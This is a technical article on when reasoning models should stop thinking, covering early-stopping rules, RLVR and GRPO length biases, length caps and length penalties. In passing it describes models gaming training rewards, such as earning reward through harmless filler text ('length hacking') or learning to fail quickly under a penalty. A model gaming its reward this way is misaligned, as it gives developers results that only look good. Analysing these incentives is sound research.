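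Hosseini and colleagues try to recognize them from changes in confidence. If $c_i$ is the confidence in the trial answer at step $i$, their rule marks the step as unstable when

$$2c_i - c_{i-1} < 0.55.$$

The left side is the confidence the next step would have if the latest change repeated. A rise from 0.40 to 0.50 gives 0.60, which passes, while a fall from 0.70 to 0.60 gives 0.50, which counts as unstable. The rule adds up the unstable steps, giving more weight to early ones because early confidence is more informative. An unstable step at token 1,000 has a weight of 1 when it occurs and about 3.1 by the time the chain reaches 8,000 tokens. Thinking ends when the total exceeds a threshold or confidence exceeds a limit that rises from 0.90 to 0.95 over the first two steps.

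Much of this signal is just chain length. The weights grow as the chain gets longer, and when Hosseini and colleagues rescaled them to add up to one, almost all of the token savings vanished. The trend in confidence adds some information, because the full rule stopped wrong chains sooner than a plain 40-step limit did at the same accuracy. But the threshold for instability depends on the average chain length on each benchmark, and a deployed model, which receives a mixture of questions, has no such average.

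Repetition is another sign of stalling, and a program can detect it without asking for trial answers. REFRAIN, the rule in *Stop When Enough*, stops at a paragraph if an earlier paragraph has proposed an answer and the current one both contains a reflective phrase, such as "let me double-check", and closely resembles an earlier paragraph. To measure resemblance, a small separate model turns each paragraph into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program computes the cosine similarity of the two lists.

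The similarity threshold is hard to choose in advance, so REFRAIN adjusts it from one question to the next. It uses a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial and error which of several options gives the highest reward. The algorithm favours thresholds that have done well recently and gives a bonus to those it has seldom tried. It doesn't have the correct answers, so the reward is the model's confidence in its final answer minus a penalty for length. A threshold that quickly produces confident wrong answers would therefore score well.

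On Qwen3-8B, REFRAIN removed 39% of the tokens on MATH-500, while accuracy fell from 91.4% to 91.2%. On GPQA-Diamond it removed 21.5%, and accuracy rose from 53.5% to 60.1%. That is 13 more correct answers out of 198, which could be partly luck.

Similarity in wording is only a rough guide to whether a paragraph adds anything. "12 × 15 = 180" and "12 × 15 = 170" look almost identical, but if the second line follows the first, the model has found a discrepancy and should keep going. REFRAIN also doesn't estimate whether the proposed answer is right. It detects repetition, and a model may repeat itself because it has finished or because it is stuck.

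The choice among these rules depends on the penalty per token. The table uses Hosseini and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over AIME, MATH-500, GSM8K and GPQA-Diamond, and its token counts include trial answers. The last two columns give accuracy minus the total token penalty for two values of the penalty per token.

| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Tokens | Reward at a price of 0.000001 | Reward at a price of 0.00005 |
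|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 78.4% | 8,344 | 0.776 | 0.367 |
| Confidence in a trial answer | 77.4% | 6,294 | 0.768 | 0.459 |
| Changes in confidence | 76.9% | 5,960 | 0.763 | 0.471 |
| Entropy after the closing token | 73.6% | 6,777 | 0.729 | 0.397 |
| Agreement between forced answers | 51.1% | 3,191 | 0.508 | 0.351 |

Below a price of about 0.000005 per token, letting the model finish is the best of the five options. Stopping based on trial-answer confidence is best from there to about 0.000015, and stopping based on changes in confidence is best up to about 0.00009. Above that, stopping as soon as successive answers agree is best. Different thresholds would change these figures, so the table compares the signals at particular settings, not at their best. None of the four early-stopping rules takes the token price as an input, so someone would have to choose new thresholds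 for each price.

### Forecasting the improvement

A forecaster can use the price per token directly. *Re-FORC*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, predicts the expected reward, $\psi(t)$, after $t$ more thinking tokens. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, $\psi(t)$ is the probability that the model answers correctly if it thinks for $t$ more tokens and then replies. $\psi(0)$ estimates the value of stopping now, and the rest of the curve estimates how that value would change with more thinking, which confidence doesn't measure.

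To produce training data, the developers generate reasoning chains of up to 8,192 tokens on mathematics problems and cut them at regular intervals. They run several continuations from the cuts and count how often the answers are right. A small network attached to the reasoning model then learns to predict these success rates from the model's internal activations. It makes separate predictions for 0, 512, 1,024 and so on up to 8,192 further tokens. The reasoning model doesn't change. Since it already computes the activations while thinking, a forecast requires no extra tokens.

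The stopping rule compares the penalty for $t$ more tokens with the expected improvement on $R$, the best reward obtained so far. The model continues if, for some horizon $t$,

$$\psi(t)(1 - R) > \lambda t, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad 1 - \frac{\lambda t}{\psi(t)} > R.$$

The largest value of $1 - \lambda t/\psi(t)$ over all horizons is called a Gittins index. If the model could get a reward this large by stopping now, further thinking would no longer be worthwhile. Suppose that 2,000 more tokens give an 80% chance of success and no other horizon does better. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.00005$ per token, the total penalty is 0.10 and the index is $1 - 0.10/0.80 = 0.875$, so the model should continue unless stopping now would give it a reward above 0.875. If $\lambda$ were four times as large, the index would be 0.50. A user can therefore change when the model stops by changing $\lambda$,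 without retraining it.

This formula suits a search with several attempts and a program that checks them, where a failed attempt loses only its tokens because an earlier success remains available. It overestimates the gain from continuing a single chain with no answer key. Take the two prefixes from the previous section, each 60% likely to be right, where 1,000 more tokens would raise the probability to 90% or to only 62%, for a penalty of 0.05. If $R$ is the estimated 0.60, the formula gives expected improvements of $0.90 \times 0.40 = 0.36$ and $0.62 \times 0.40 \approx 0.25$. Both exceed the penalty, so the model would continue from both prefixes. The real gains are 0.30 and 0.02, so it should stop at the second. The error arises because the formula treats the later answer as an independent second attempt, although it will usually be the same as the earlier one.

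For a single chain, the appropriate test is whether $\psi(t) - \psi(0)$ exceeds $\lambda t$ at some horizon $t$, and the same forecasts provide both $\psi(t)$ and $\psi(0)$. Checking many horizons also catches late gains like the one in the equation example, because a forecast that extends past the second step includes the jump. The test still slightly undervalues continuing, because it assumes the model will generate a fixed number of further tokens when it could stop sooner.

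Early stopping with *Re-FORC* used up to 24% less compute than fixed token limits at the same accuracy. *Re-FORC* can also use its forecasts to choose which of several models should answer a question. This raised peak accuracy 1.7 percentage points above that of the largest model alone, and matched the largest model's accuracy with up to 12% less compute. When the system could sample many chains per question, its accuracy at the highest compute level was on average 8.8 points higher than that of confidence-based methods.

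The 24% saving is relative to limits that ignore the question, which are easy to beat, so it doesn't show how close the rule comes to the achievable optimum. The forecasts become more accurate as the chain progresses, so they are weakest early on, when stopping would save most. They are also sometimes too optimistic, and the model then continues without benefit. The longest horizon is short for hard problems. In the tests by Hosseini and colleagues, Qwen3-4B's chains on AIME averaged more than 16,000 tokens, about twice the length of the longest chains in the forecaster's training data. If the reasoning model is trained further, the forecasts can become wrong, and so can a trained stopping policy such as the one in *OS-Pruner*.

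### Whether models already know when to stop

A reasoning model would not need a separate forecaster if it already had this information. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* that it does, but that ordinary sampling hides it.

They first measure how early the right answer appears by dividing the number of the step where it first appears by the total number of steps, counting each line as a step. A ratio of 1 means the chain ended as soon as the answer appeared. In one example, the model derived the right answer within 500 tokens and then wrote 452 more. Across three models on MATH-500, more than half of the samples contained steps after the first correct answer.

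Those extra steps look wasteful only to someone who has the answer key. Wald's test would also score badly on this measure, because the tester often keeps tossing the coin when the results already favor the correct side. Similarly, a model that has just derived a number has not yet established that the number is right. The ratio therefore measures how far the model is from stopping with perfect hindsight, and even the best possible stopping rule would leave some of that gap. It also covers only chains that ended correctly, so it omits those in which further thinking replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

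The main evidence comes from a search through many possible chains. The program keeps $m$ candidate prefixes at a time. It extends each of them with its $2m$ most probable next tokens, and from the resulting $2m^2$ candidates it keeps the $m$ with the highest average log-probability per token,

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $x$ is the question, $y_i$ is the $i$-th token and $\pi$ is the probability that the model gave it. With $m = 4$, each round compares 32 candidates and keeps four. The search ends as soon as one candidate reaches the closing token, and the model then writes its answer.

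Huang and colleagues tried this on 100 MATH-500 problems with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a limit of 10,000 tokens. Random sampling reached an accuracy of 0.84 with 3,419 tokens per response, while the search reached 0.92 with 2,609. A version that ranked candidates only by the probability of the newest token reached 0.79 with 2,129.

With 100 problems, each of these accuracies has a standard error of roughly three to four points, so the eight-point gain is suggestive but not certain. The random-sampling baseline is also low compared with the 91.6% that the same model reached without any search in the main evaluation on all 500 problems. The sample of problems, the token limit or the sampling settings may have lowered the baseline.

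Even if the gain is real, it could have come from better reasoning instead of better stopping, because the search changes both. Several of the paper's results point to better reasoning. When the closing token appeared in the search, it consistently ranked first among the possible next tokens. Ordinary decoding that always picks the most probable token would therefore have stopped at the same place if it had reached the same prefix.

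A second comparison supports this reading. SAGE, a faster version of the search, extends candidates by whole steps instead of tokens. Huang and colleagues compared it with a version that samples one step at a time without exploring alternatives. Both versions stop when the model produces the closing token. SAGE still did better with a generous step limit, and Huang and colleagues attribute the difference solely to its exploration of chains.

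One result does suggest that the closing token carries information. In the version that ranks candidates by their newest token, requiring the closing token to be among the top four next tokens instead of the top eight raised accuracy from 0.79 to 0.89 and lengthened responses from 2,129 to 2,609 tokens. The token's rank may mark good stopping points, or longer thinking alone may have helped. Stopping at random points with the same average length would separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

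The search also uses many tokens. It generates four candidates of about 2,200 thinking tokens each and a final answer of about 400, for a total of about 9,200. With a penalty of 0.00005 per generated token, the search scores $0.92 - 0.46 = 0.46$ and random sampling scores $0.84 - 0.17 = 0.67$. The search is therefore worse for answering a single question at this penalty, despite its shorter final response.

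Training can spread that extra computation over many later questions. Huang and colleagues replaced two of the eight responses in each GRPO group with responses found by SAGE. After this training, Qwen3-8B scored 95.0% on MATH-500 with 3,015 tokens, compared with 93.6% and 4,470 tokens after ordinary GRPO. The trained models also ended more of their reasoning chains directly after the first correct answer. Models can evidently learn to stop sooner from well-chosen examples, but they may not have had this skill before training. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) reports that training a model to predict its own confidence also shortened its reasoning, with about the same accuracy.

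A test of whether a model can detect when to stop should change only its tendency to end the reasoning, not the reasoning itself. Liu and Wang came close to this. They noticed that the closing token was often among the ten most probable at the end of a sentence, but that words such as "wait" or "but" tended to be more probable. So they raised the closing token's probability, and raised it more where the model's predictions were more concentrated. If the token ranked high mainly where the answer was ready, this should have saved tokens with little loss of accuracy. For the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on MATH-500, it halved the tokens but lowered accuracy from 91% to 68%. The boost was crude, and a gentler one might lower accuracy less, but in this model a high rank for the closing token did not reliably indicate that the thinking could end.

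## What a reward for correct answers alone teaches about stopping

In basic RLVR, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 whether it takes 500 tokens or 50,000. Stopping at a prefix is therefore better only if the model is more likely to be right by answering there than by continuing. A short calculation for a single position in the chain shows how strongly training acts on the difference between these two probabilities.

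### The training signal on the closing token

Suppose the model has reached some prefix and gives the closing token a probability of $h$. Let $p$ be the chance of a right answer if the thinking ends here, and $q$ the chance of a right answer if the model writes any other token and then carries on in its usual way. The expected reward is

$$J = hp + (1-h)q.$$

The model doesn't output $h$ directly. It computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If the closing token's logit $z$ rises slightly while the others stay the same, $h$ rises at the rate $h(1-h)$. The other tokens keep their proportions to one another, so $p$ and $q$ don't change. The gradient, which is the rate at which expected reward changes with the logit, is therefore

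$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z} = h(1-h)(p-q).$$

Training raises the logit if stopping is more likely than continuing to give a right answer, and lowers it if stopping is less likely to. The factor $h(1-h)$ peaks at $h = 0.5$ and is tiny when $h$ is close to 0. With $p = 0.90$ and $q = 0.92$, the gradient is −0.005 if the closing token has a probability of one half, but only −0.00001 if it has a probability of 1 in 2,000. The signal is therefore strongest where stopping is already plausible, such as the end of a paragraph that states a result.

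Once an answer has settled, $p$ and $q$ are equal and the gradient is zero. A model that rechecks a settled result ten times gets the same reward as one that stops immediately. How long it continues then depends on behavior learned in earlier training, side effects of what it learns from other questions, and quirks of the training algorithm.

Stopping and continuing rarely give exactly the same chance of a right answer, though, and even a tiny difference gives the gradient a direction. If a 3,000-token check raises that chance from 0.900 to 0.901, training favours the check. With a penalty of 0.00005 per token, the check would lose 0.15 in reward, 150 times what it gains. Training can also favour stopping, if the model tends to abandon a right answer when it continues from a given prefix. But measurements by Zhou and colleagues suggest that continuing helps more often than it hurts, at least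 in small models.

Rewarding only correct answers most clearly encourages a model to continue when it has no good answer yet. If a guess has a 2% chance of being right and further thinking would raise that to 5%, continuing has the higher expected reward, even though 19 of every 20 chains will still fail. Wrong answers should therefore tend to be longer than right ones, even with an unbiased training algorithm. When a question is missing a premise, the same habit only wastes tokens.

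The gradient differs from the Bellman comparison only in that the continuation value is calculated as if the model will stop optimally later, while $q$ is calculated from its present stopping habits. In the earlier equation example, accuracy stayed at 0.30 after the setup step and rose to 0.80 after the solution. If the model stops 90% of the time after setting up the equation, $q$ at the start is $0.9 \times 0.30 + 0.1 \times 0.80 = 0.35$. If it stops there 10% of the time, $q$ is 0.75. The signal to continue at the start is then nine times as strong, because $q$ exceeds the accuracy of stopping immediately by 0.45 instead of 0.05. As a model gets better at finishing long calculations, training pushes it harder to begin them, so response length can grow faster and faster under a fixed reward.

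### Length caps as deadlines

Every training run limits the length of responses, because memory and time are finite. A response that reaches the limit before giving an answer receives a reward of 0. This lowers $q$ at prefixes from which the model is likely to run out of tokens.

Suppose a settled answer is 90% likely to be right. Far from the cap, the gradient is zero. If a fifth of the continuations would reach the cap, $q$ falls to $0.90 \times 0.80 = 0.72$, and stopping has an advantage of 18 percentage points. A cap can also teach guessing. If a guess has a 5% chance of being right, 95% of continuations would run out of tokens, and half of the others would succeed, then $q$ is 2.5% and guessing is better.

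The model gets no count of its remaining tokens, but it processes each token together with its position in the text, so it can in principle learn to treat token 7,000 differently from token 700. It might also learn to stop sooner in general.

Caps have a large effect in practice. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained two small DeepSeek models with a cap of 8,192 tokens, then tested them under that cap and a looser one of 32,768. Before training, the tighter cap lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 55.3% to 39.3%. After training, it lowered accuracy only from 54.4% to 51.7%. Accuracy under the looser cap barely changed with training, so the model had mainly learned to finish in time. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's loss from the tighter cap shrank from 9.6 points to 4.3, but its accuracy under the looser cap also rose,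 from 28.8% to 36.4%, so better reasoning may account for part of the change.

A model can learn the deadline from either its right or its wrong responses. Every right response fits under the cap, so reinforcing them favours chains that finish in time. The wrong responses include those that ran out of tokens, so discouraging wrong responses also discourages overlong chains. Mu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on each kind alone. Training on right responses cut the accuracy loss caused by the deadline to 1.3 points but lowered accuracy under the looser cap to 49.2%. Training on wrong responses cut the loss to 3.9 points and kept accuracy under the looser cap at 54.9%.

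Developers can change the deadline during training. A common schedule raises the cap from 8,192 tokens to 16,384 and then 24,576. With this schedule, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 40.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 36.4% after training at 8,192 tokens alone. The later stages also added about 700 training updates, so the higher cap may not explain the whole gain.

### Shared parameters and noisy credit

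The calculation for a single prefix assumes that training can adjust the closing token's logit there without changing it elsewhere. In a real model, the same parameters produce that logit at every position and for every question. An update that makes the model think longer about a hard geometry problem can also make it think longer about simple arithmetic, where the correctness reward does little to encourage stopping.

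Suppose training could only raise or lower the closing token's logit by the same amount everywhere. The gradient would then be the average of $(1-h)(p-q)$ over the places where the model stops. Questions with settled answers would add nothing to this average, so a minority of questions on which more thinking helps could make the model think longer on every question.

GRPO adds to this problem because the model learns nothing from a group without a wrong response. If a model answers a question correctly 99% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight responses contain no wrong response. Mu and colleagues sampled eight responses to each problem in two popular training sets. Only 46.9% of the problems in one and 27.1% in the other had both right and wrong responses.

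Even in mixed groups, the easiest questions, on which long thinking is least useful, have little influence on what the model learns about stopping. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that in GRPO the total weight on right responses is proportional to $\sqrt{s(1-s)}$, where $s$ is the share of responses that are right. In a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the weight is proportional to $s(1-s)$. A question with a 99% success rate therefore has a fifth of the weight of one with a 50% success rate under GRPO, and a twenty-fifth under the variant.

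Training also has to estimate $p - q$ from single outcomes, since each response stops in one place and is either right or wrong. If a correct response repeats its check ten times, GRPO reinforces all ten repetitions. This averages out over many samples, but small differences take a lot of data to detect. Distinguishing a 90% success rate from 92% with reasonable confidence takes about 1,600 responses that stop at comparable prefixes and 1,600 that continue.

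Assigning credit to separate parts of a response would reduce the noise, but it can create new incentives. *Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to find the first mistake in each wrong response, and treats the tokens before it more favourably than those after it. The formula allows a positive reward for the part before the mistake. That part rarely contains the closing token, so rewarding it makes stopping less likely at every position it covers, and a model could earn more reward by writing long stretches of harmless text. *Cliff* sets this reward to zero to avoid such length hacking. Partly for the same reason, it treats a response that exceeds the length limit as wrong from its first token.

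### GRPO's division by length

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, attribute the growth in response length during training to the combination of two features of GRPO, which gives every token in a response the same score and divides by the response's length. But only the division distorts the signal. Equal scores alone can't bias the model toward length, because when the only reward comes at the end, every token has the same future reward and should get the same score.

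Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this distortion in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. The original GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response before it averages over the responses in the group, so each token in a response with score $A$ and length $L$ gets a weight of $A/L$. In the earlier example with two right responses out of eight, each wrong response scored −0.58. That is −0.00058 per token for a wrong response of 1,000 tokens and −0.000058 for one of 10,000, so GRPO penalizes each token of the longer response a tenth as much. Each right response scored +1.73, and GRPO reinforces each token of a 1,000-token right response ten times as strongly as each token of a 10,000-token one.

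This changes what happens after an answer has settled. Suppose the model can stop now, for a total length of $L_1$, or go on to a total of $L_2$ and give the same answer. The signal on the closing token's logit is no longer zero but

$$h(1-h)\,A\left(\frac{1}{L_1} - \frac{1}{L_2}\right).$$

With lengths of 1,000 and 2,000, the part after $h(1-h)$ is about +0.00087 for a right answer and −0.00029 for a wrong one. Training therefore favours stopping after the right answer and continuing after the wrong one, although continuing would change neither. The model can't see the score while it is thinking, so it can instead learn to stop when its answer looks likely to be right and continue when it looks likely to be wrong. This habit is sensible if more thinking can correct the answer, but otherwise it only makes wrong answers longer.

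It is less clear whether the division lengthens responses overall. The scores in a group add up to zero, so the two right responses have the same total weight as the six wrong ones, about 3.46. For the earlier example of a model that can only adjust one closing probability for all positions, GRPO's signal is proportional to the sum of $A/L$ over the group. If the right responses have 1,000 tokens each and the wrong ones 3,000, the right ones contribute +0.0035 and the wrong ones −0.0012, so the net effect is to shorten responses. The division lengthens wrong responses only to the extent that the model can distinguish them from right ones as it writes, or when enough of them are very short to outweigh the right responses.

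### Tests of the length bias

Liu, Chen and colleagues tested a correction called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which removes the divisions by length and by the group's standard deviation. They used both GRPO and Dr. GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with no previous reinforcement learning, on problems from the MATH competition set. With GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving. With Dr. GRPO, length levelled off, and wrong answers on five test benchmarks were substantially shorter. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions, the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the division by length.

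Five popular open-source implementations of PPO, the older algorithm from which GRPO derives, had the same flaw. They divided by response length, although PPO's definition doesn't. Liu, Chen and colleagues suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every text sample has the same length and the division does no harm. However, removing the division makes the gradient estimates vary more from one batch to the next, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out.

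Samineni and colleagues studied why wrong responses grow long, using Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver writes an arithmetic expression that equals a target number. They compared GRPO with simpler training that only makes right responses more likely. With GRPO, right responses grew slightly, while wrong ones first shrank and then grew substantially. With the simpler training, both kinds stayed about the same length. A third method, which also made wrong responses less likely, reproduced the growth, so learning from wrong responses seems necessary for the effect.

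The experiment doesn't show that the longer answers were wasteful. GRPO reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with 53.6% for training on right responses alone. The puzzles the model still got wrong were fewer and probably harder, and its responses to them may have been long from the start of training. Tracking response lengths on the same puzzles throughout training would distinguish a change in how long the model's responses are from a change in which puzzles it fails.

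The effect can also be very small. In *R²PO*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured responses to 100 GSM8K problems early and late in GRPO training. Wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens on average, while right ones stayed at 212. Accuracy was about 80%, so each average for wrong answers covers only about 20 responses, and even this small increase is uncertain.

Removing the division also made little difference to accuracy in the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Mu and colleagues trained with the 8,192-token cap. After learning from right responses, the model scored 34.0% on AIME 2024 with the division and 33.7% without it; after learning from wrong ones, it scored 35.0% with the division and 33.2% without it. The model adapted to the cap about equally well either way, so the deadline effect doesn't depend on GRPO's length bias.

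The difficulty of the training questions also affects response length. In *Fast-Slow Thinking for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning*, Xiao, Gan and colleagues (2025) sorted geometry problems by how often an image-and-text model solved them in eight attempts, then trained the model on them. Training on hard problems alone made responses much longer but only slightly more accurate, while training on easy problems made them shorter and improved accuracy.

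Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the division by length, because hard problems produce more wrong responses. But the scores in a group always cancel, so having more wrong responses doesn't increase their total weight. The closing-token gradient could also explain the result without any bias, because on hard problems the model seldom has a good answer to stop with, so even a small chance of success favours continuing. Repeating the training without the division would help decide between the two explanations.

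### Why responses sometimes shrink

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, agree that GRPO has a length bias but consider its impact "not very significant", because the contributions of right and wrong responses generally balance. They find a much stronger effect in group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), a 2025 variant of GRPO, where it makes responses shorter.

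The difference comes from clipping. During training, the algorithm divides the probability the updated model gives a response by the probability it had when the model generated it. If this ratio has already moved far enough in the intended direction, clipping removes the contribution from the update. GRPO clips token by token, while GSPO clips whole responses using a ratio averaged over tokens, which brings the division by length back into the gradient.

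A common setting leaves more room for probabilities to rise than to fall. In the experiments by Liu, Yin and colleagues, the ratio could rise by 0.25% but fall by only 0.2%. Wrong responses, whose probabilities are falling, reach their limit sooner, so GSPO discards more of them. Right responses then outweigh wrong ones, and dividing by length gives the shortest right responses the most weight per token, so responses keep getting shorter.

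This happened when Liu, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model for images and text. Under otherwise identical settings, response length grew with GRPO and collapsed with GSPO. With GSPO, length collapsed when the training data was a broad set of science questions with images, but grew when the data also included harder mathematics problems. On those problems, longer thinking probably raised the success rate enough to outweigh the bias.

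The correction, length-unbiased sequence policy optimization (LUSPO), multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels the division. For Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the average response from 2,611 tokens to 3,940 and raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 11.8% to 14.7%. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the average rose from 6,757 tokens to 11,014, and accuracy from 76.7% to 83.6%. Both algorithms used the same reward, which included a bonus for correct formatting and a small penalty for responses close to the cap, in addition to the reward for correctness.

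The evidence for a strong bias in GSPO is good because LUSPO changes only the weighting by length. The claim that the bias is modest in GRPO rests mainly on the argument about balance. That claim is consistent with the small change that Wang, Xu and colleagues measured, but less so with the late growth that Liu, Chen and colleagues saw. The two positions are compatible if the size of the bias depends on how much response lengths vary and how well the model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

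### Averaging over tokens

Decoupled clip and dynamic sampling policy optimization (DAPO), a widely used successor to GRPO, also removes the division, by averaging over all the tokens in a group at once. If a group of responses contains $N$ tokens in total, every token in a response with score $A$ gets a weight of $A/N$, whatever the length of that response. The signal on the closing token after a settled answer is then almost zero, as in the original calculation.

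Long responses now have more total influence because they contain more tokens. In the group with two right responses of 1,000 tokens and six wrong ones of 3,000, the wrong side has three times the total weight of the right. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this a bias in *Balanced Aggregation* and show that the two sides' weights are proportional to their average lengths. However, the exact gradient of expected reward also sums over tokens and has the same imbalance. The imbalance can make training unstable, but unlike GRPO's division, it doesn't depart from the goal of maximizing correct answers.

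Zeng and colleagues propose an alternative, Balanced Aggregation, which averages over the tokens of right responses and the tokens of wrong responses separately, then weights each average by the number of responses in its set. This restores the balance between the two sets without favouring short responses within either. The table compares the algorithms and omits clipping except in GSPO.

| Algorithm | What it divides a response's score by | Signal after a right answer settles | Signal after a wrong answer settles |
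|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The response's own length | Stop | Continue |
| GSPO | The response's own length, after discarding clipped responses | Stop | Continue, but weaker because it discards more wrong responses |
| Dr. GRPO | A constant | None | None |
| LUSPO | Nothing | None | None |
| DAPO | The total length of the group | Almost none | Almost none |
| Balanced Aggregation | The average length of right or of wrong responses | Almost none | Almost none |

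No averaging rule gave the best accuracy for every model and training set. Zeng and colleagues trained two Qwen models on each of two sets of mathematics problems and averaged the results over six benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaging over tokens reached a higher peak accuracy than GRPO's rule on both training sets, by 0.2 and 1.3 points. For Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO's rule finished training 1.2 and 2.7 points ahead of averaging over tokens. Balanced Aggregation had the highest final accuracy in three of the four combinations. Most of these differences are small enough that repeated runs might change the order.

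### Longer responses and better answers

If responses grow because thinking longer makes right answers more likely, the growth should survive when developers remove the algorithm's biases, and some of it does. In the comparison by Liu, Chen and colleagues, responses got longer as the reward rose under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Later, when the reward was hardly improving, responses kept growing only under GRPO. The division by length can explain this later growth, but not the early growth under both algorithms.

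LUSPO made responses longer and more accurate by removing GSPO's bias toward short ones. Shorter responses, like longer ones, can therefore be an artefact of the algorithm, so a developer who sees responses shrink under GSPO can't conclude that the model has become more efficient.

Longer responses often contain more phrases such as "wait" and "let me verify", which researchers have sometimes taken as a sign that reinforcement learning has taught the model to reflect. But Liu, Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already produced such phrases before DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train it into the reasoning model R1-Zero. R1-Zero produced more of them, but its responses that contained them weren't necessarily more accurate. Harder problems probably prompt both more reflection and more mistakes, so reflection may still be useful.

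Even without GRPO's division by length, training can make responses longer than the length that gives the greatest accuracy. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained several models under matched conditions with DAPO's averaging, both with and without a length penalty. Without a penalty, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged more than 12,000 tokens on AIME 2024 and got 19.5% right. The best penalized version averaged about 6,600 tokens and got 24.7% right. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model also did best at an intermediate length, on both mathematics and programming. For Qwen3-1.7B, however, training without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalized version on most benchmarks.

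To find out why accuracy fell, Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each question. As responses grew longer, the most common answer was right on more questions, even where the accuracy of individual responses had levelled off or fallen. More thinking had therefore improved the most common answer, but it had also scattered individual responses more widely around it, making any single one less reliable.

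A reward for correct answers should in principle discourage this, since it scores single responses and not majority votes. The runs may have overshot because accuracy differences of a few points are hard to detect from single outcomes, or because longer thinking helped more on the training problems than on AIME. Nohara and colleagues also capped training responses at about 16,000 tokens, which may have contributed. The average response was above 12,000 tokens, so some chains probably came close to the cap before they reached an answer.

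## What length penalties teach about stopping

A length penalty reduces a model's reward as its chain of thought gets longer. Developers usually pick a formula because it trains well, but every formula also sets how much accuracy further thinking must add to be worthwhile. That threshold determines which chains of thought the penalty shortens.

### Charging every response

The simplest penalty subtracts a charge $c$ for each token, whether the answer is right or wrong. Suppose a model has written $L$ tokens and its forced answer has a probability $p$ of being right. It could write $d$ more tokens and raise that probability by $g$. Stopping is worth $p - cL$ and continuing is worth $p + g - c(L+d)$, so continuing is better if

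$$g > cd.$$

With $c = 0.0001$, another 1,000 tokens are worth generating only if they raise accuracy by at least 10 percentage points, whatever the current accuracy or length. This is the Bellman comparison between stopping and continuing, with a penalty of $c$ per token. If $c$ matches the actual cost of a token, the right stopping rule earns the highest expected reward.

Training with a length penalty often goes wrong. With a uniform penalty, GRPO also learns from questions on which every response fails. The shortest failure gets the highest score, so the model learns to fail quickly. It may then give up on hard questions before it has learned to solve them.

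GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes this worse, as Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, show with a short calculation. Suppose every response to a question is right, and the penalty spreads the rewards evenly between $1-\alpha$ and 1. The mean is $1-\alpha/2$ and the standard deviation is $\alpha/\sqrt{12}$, so the shortest response scores

$$\frac{\alpha/2}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}} = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.73.$$

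The size of the penalty cancels out, so a tiny penalty has as much effect as a large one. Accuracy on that question is not at risk, but the model uses the same parameters to answer harder ones. When Arora and Zanette left the division in, length and accuracy both fell sharply.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, added a length penalty to the reward at several strengths, and each time responses shrank rapidly and performance dropped. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, used a uniform length penalty that, for a response at the length limit, equaled the reward for a correct answer. Qwen3-4B's responses first got shorter without losing accuracy, but later grew again, mainly because wrong answers got longer. The penalty's incentive can't explain this growth, since longer wrong answers receive less reward. He, Zhou and colleagues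 suspect that continued shortening damaged the model's ability to complete a solution, so that it wrote incoherent text instead.

### Charging only right answers

Many developers charge only right answers and give every wrong one a reward of zero. Stopping is then worth $p(1-cL)$ and continuing is worth $(p+g)(1-c(L+d))$, so the model should continue if

$$g > \frac{pcd}{1-c(L+d)}.$$

With $c = 0.0001$, $L = 2{,}000$ and $d = 1{,}000$, the required gain is about 0.129 at $p = 0.9$ and about 0.014 at $p = 0.1$. Under the uniform charge, it is 0.1 in both cases. An answer that is 90% likely to be right can improve by at most 0.1, so no check that takes 1,000 tokens is worthwhile, even one that would make the answer certain to be right. Under the uniform charge, that check would just break even.

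When a length penalty applies only to correct answers, shortening an attempt that will probably fail barely raises its expected reward, and shortening a hopeless one doesn't raise it at all. This is a problem because failed chains are often the longest.

The number of tokens already written also affects this decision, even though stopping can't undo them. At $p = 0.5$, another 1,000 tokens must raise accuracy by about 7 percentage points if the chain has 2,000 tokens, but by 50 if it has 8,000. This is because each token reduces the reward for a right answer, so further gains in accuracy are worth less. The reward reaches zero at 10,000 tokens, and beyond that a right answer would score lower than a wrong one, so practical formulas cap the penalty.

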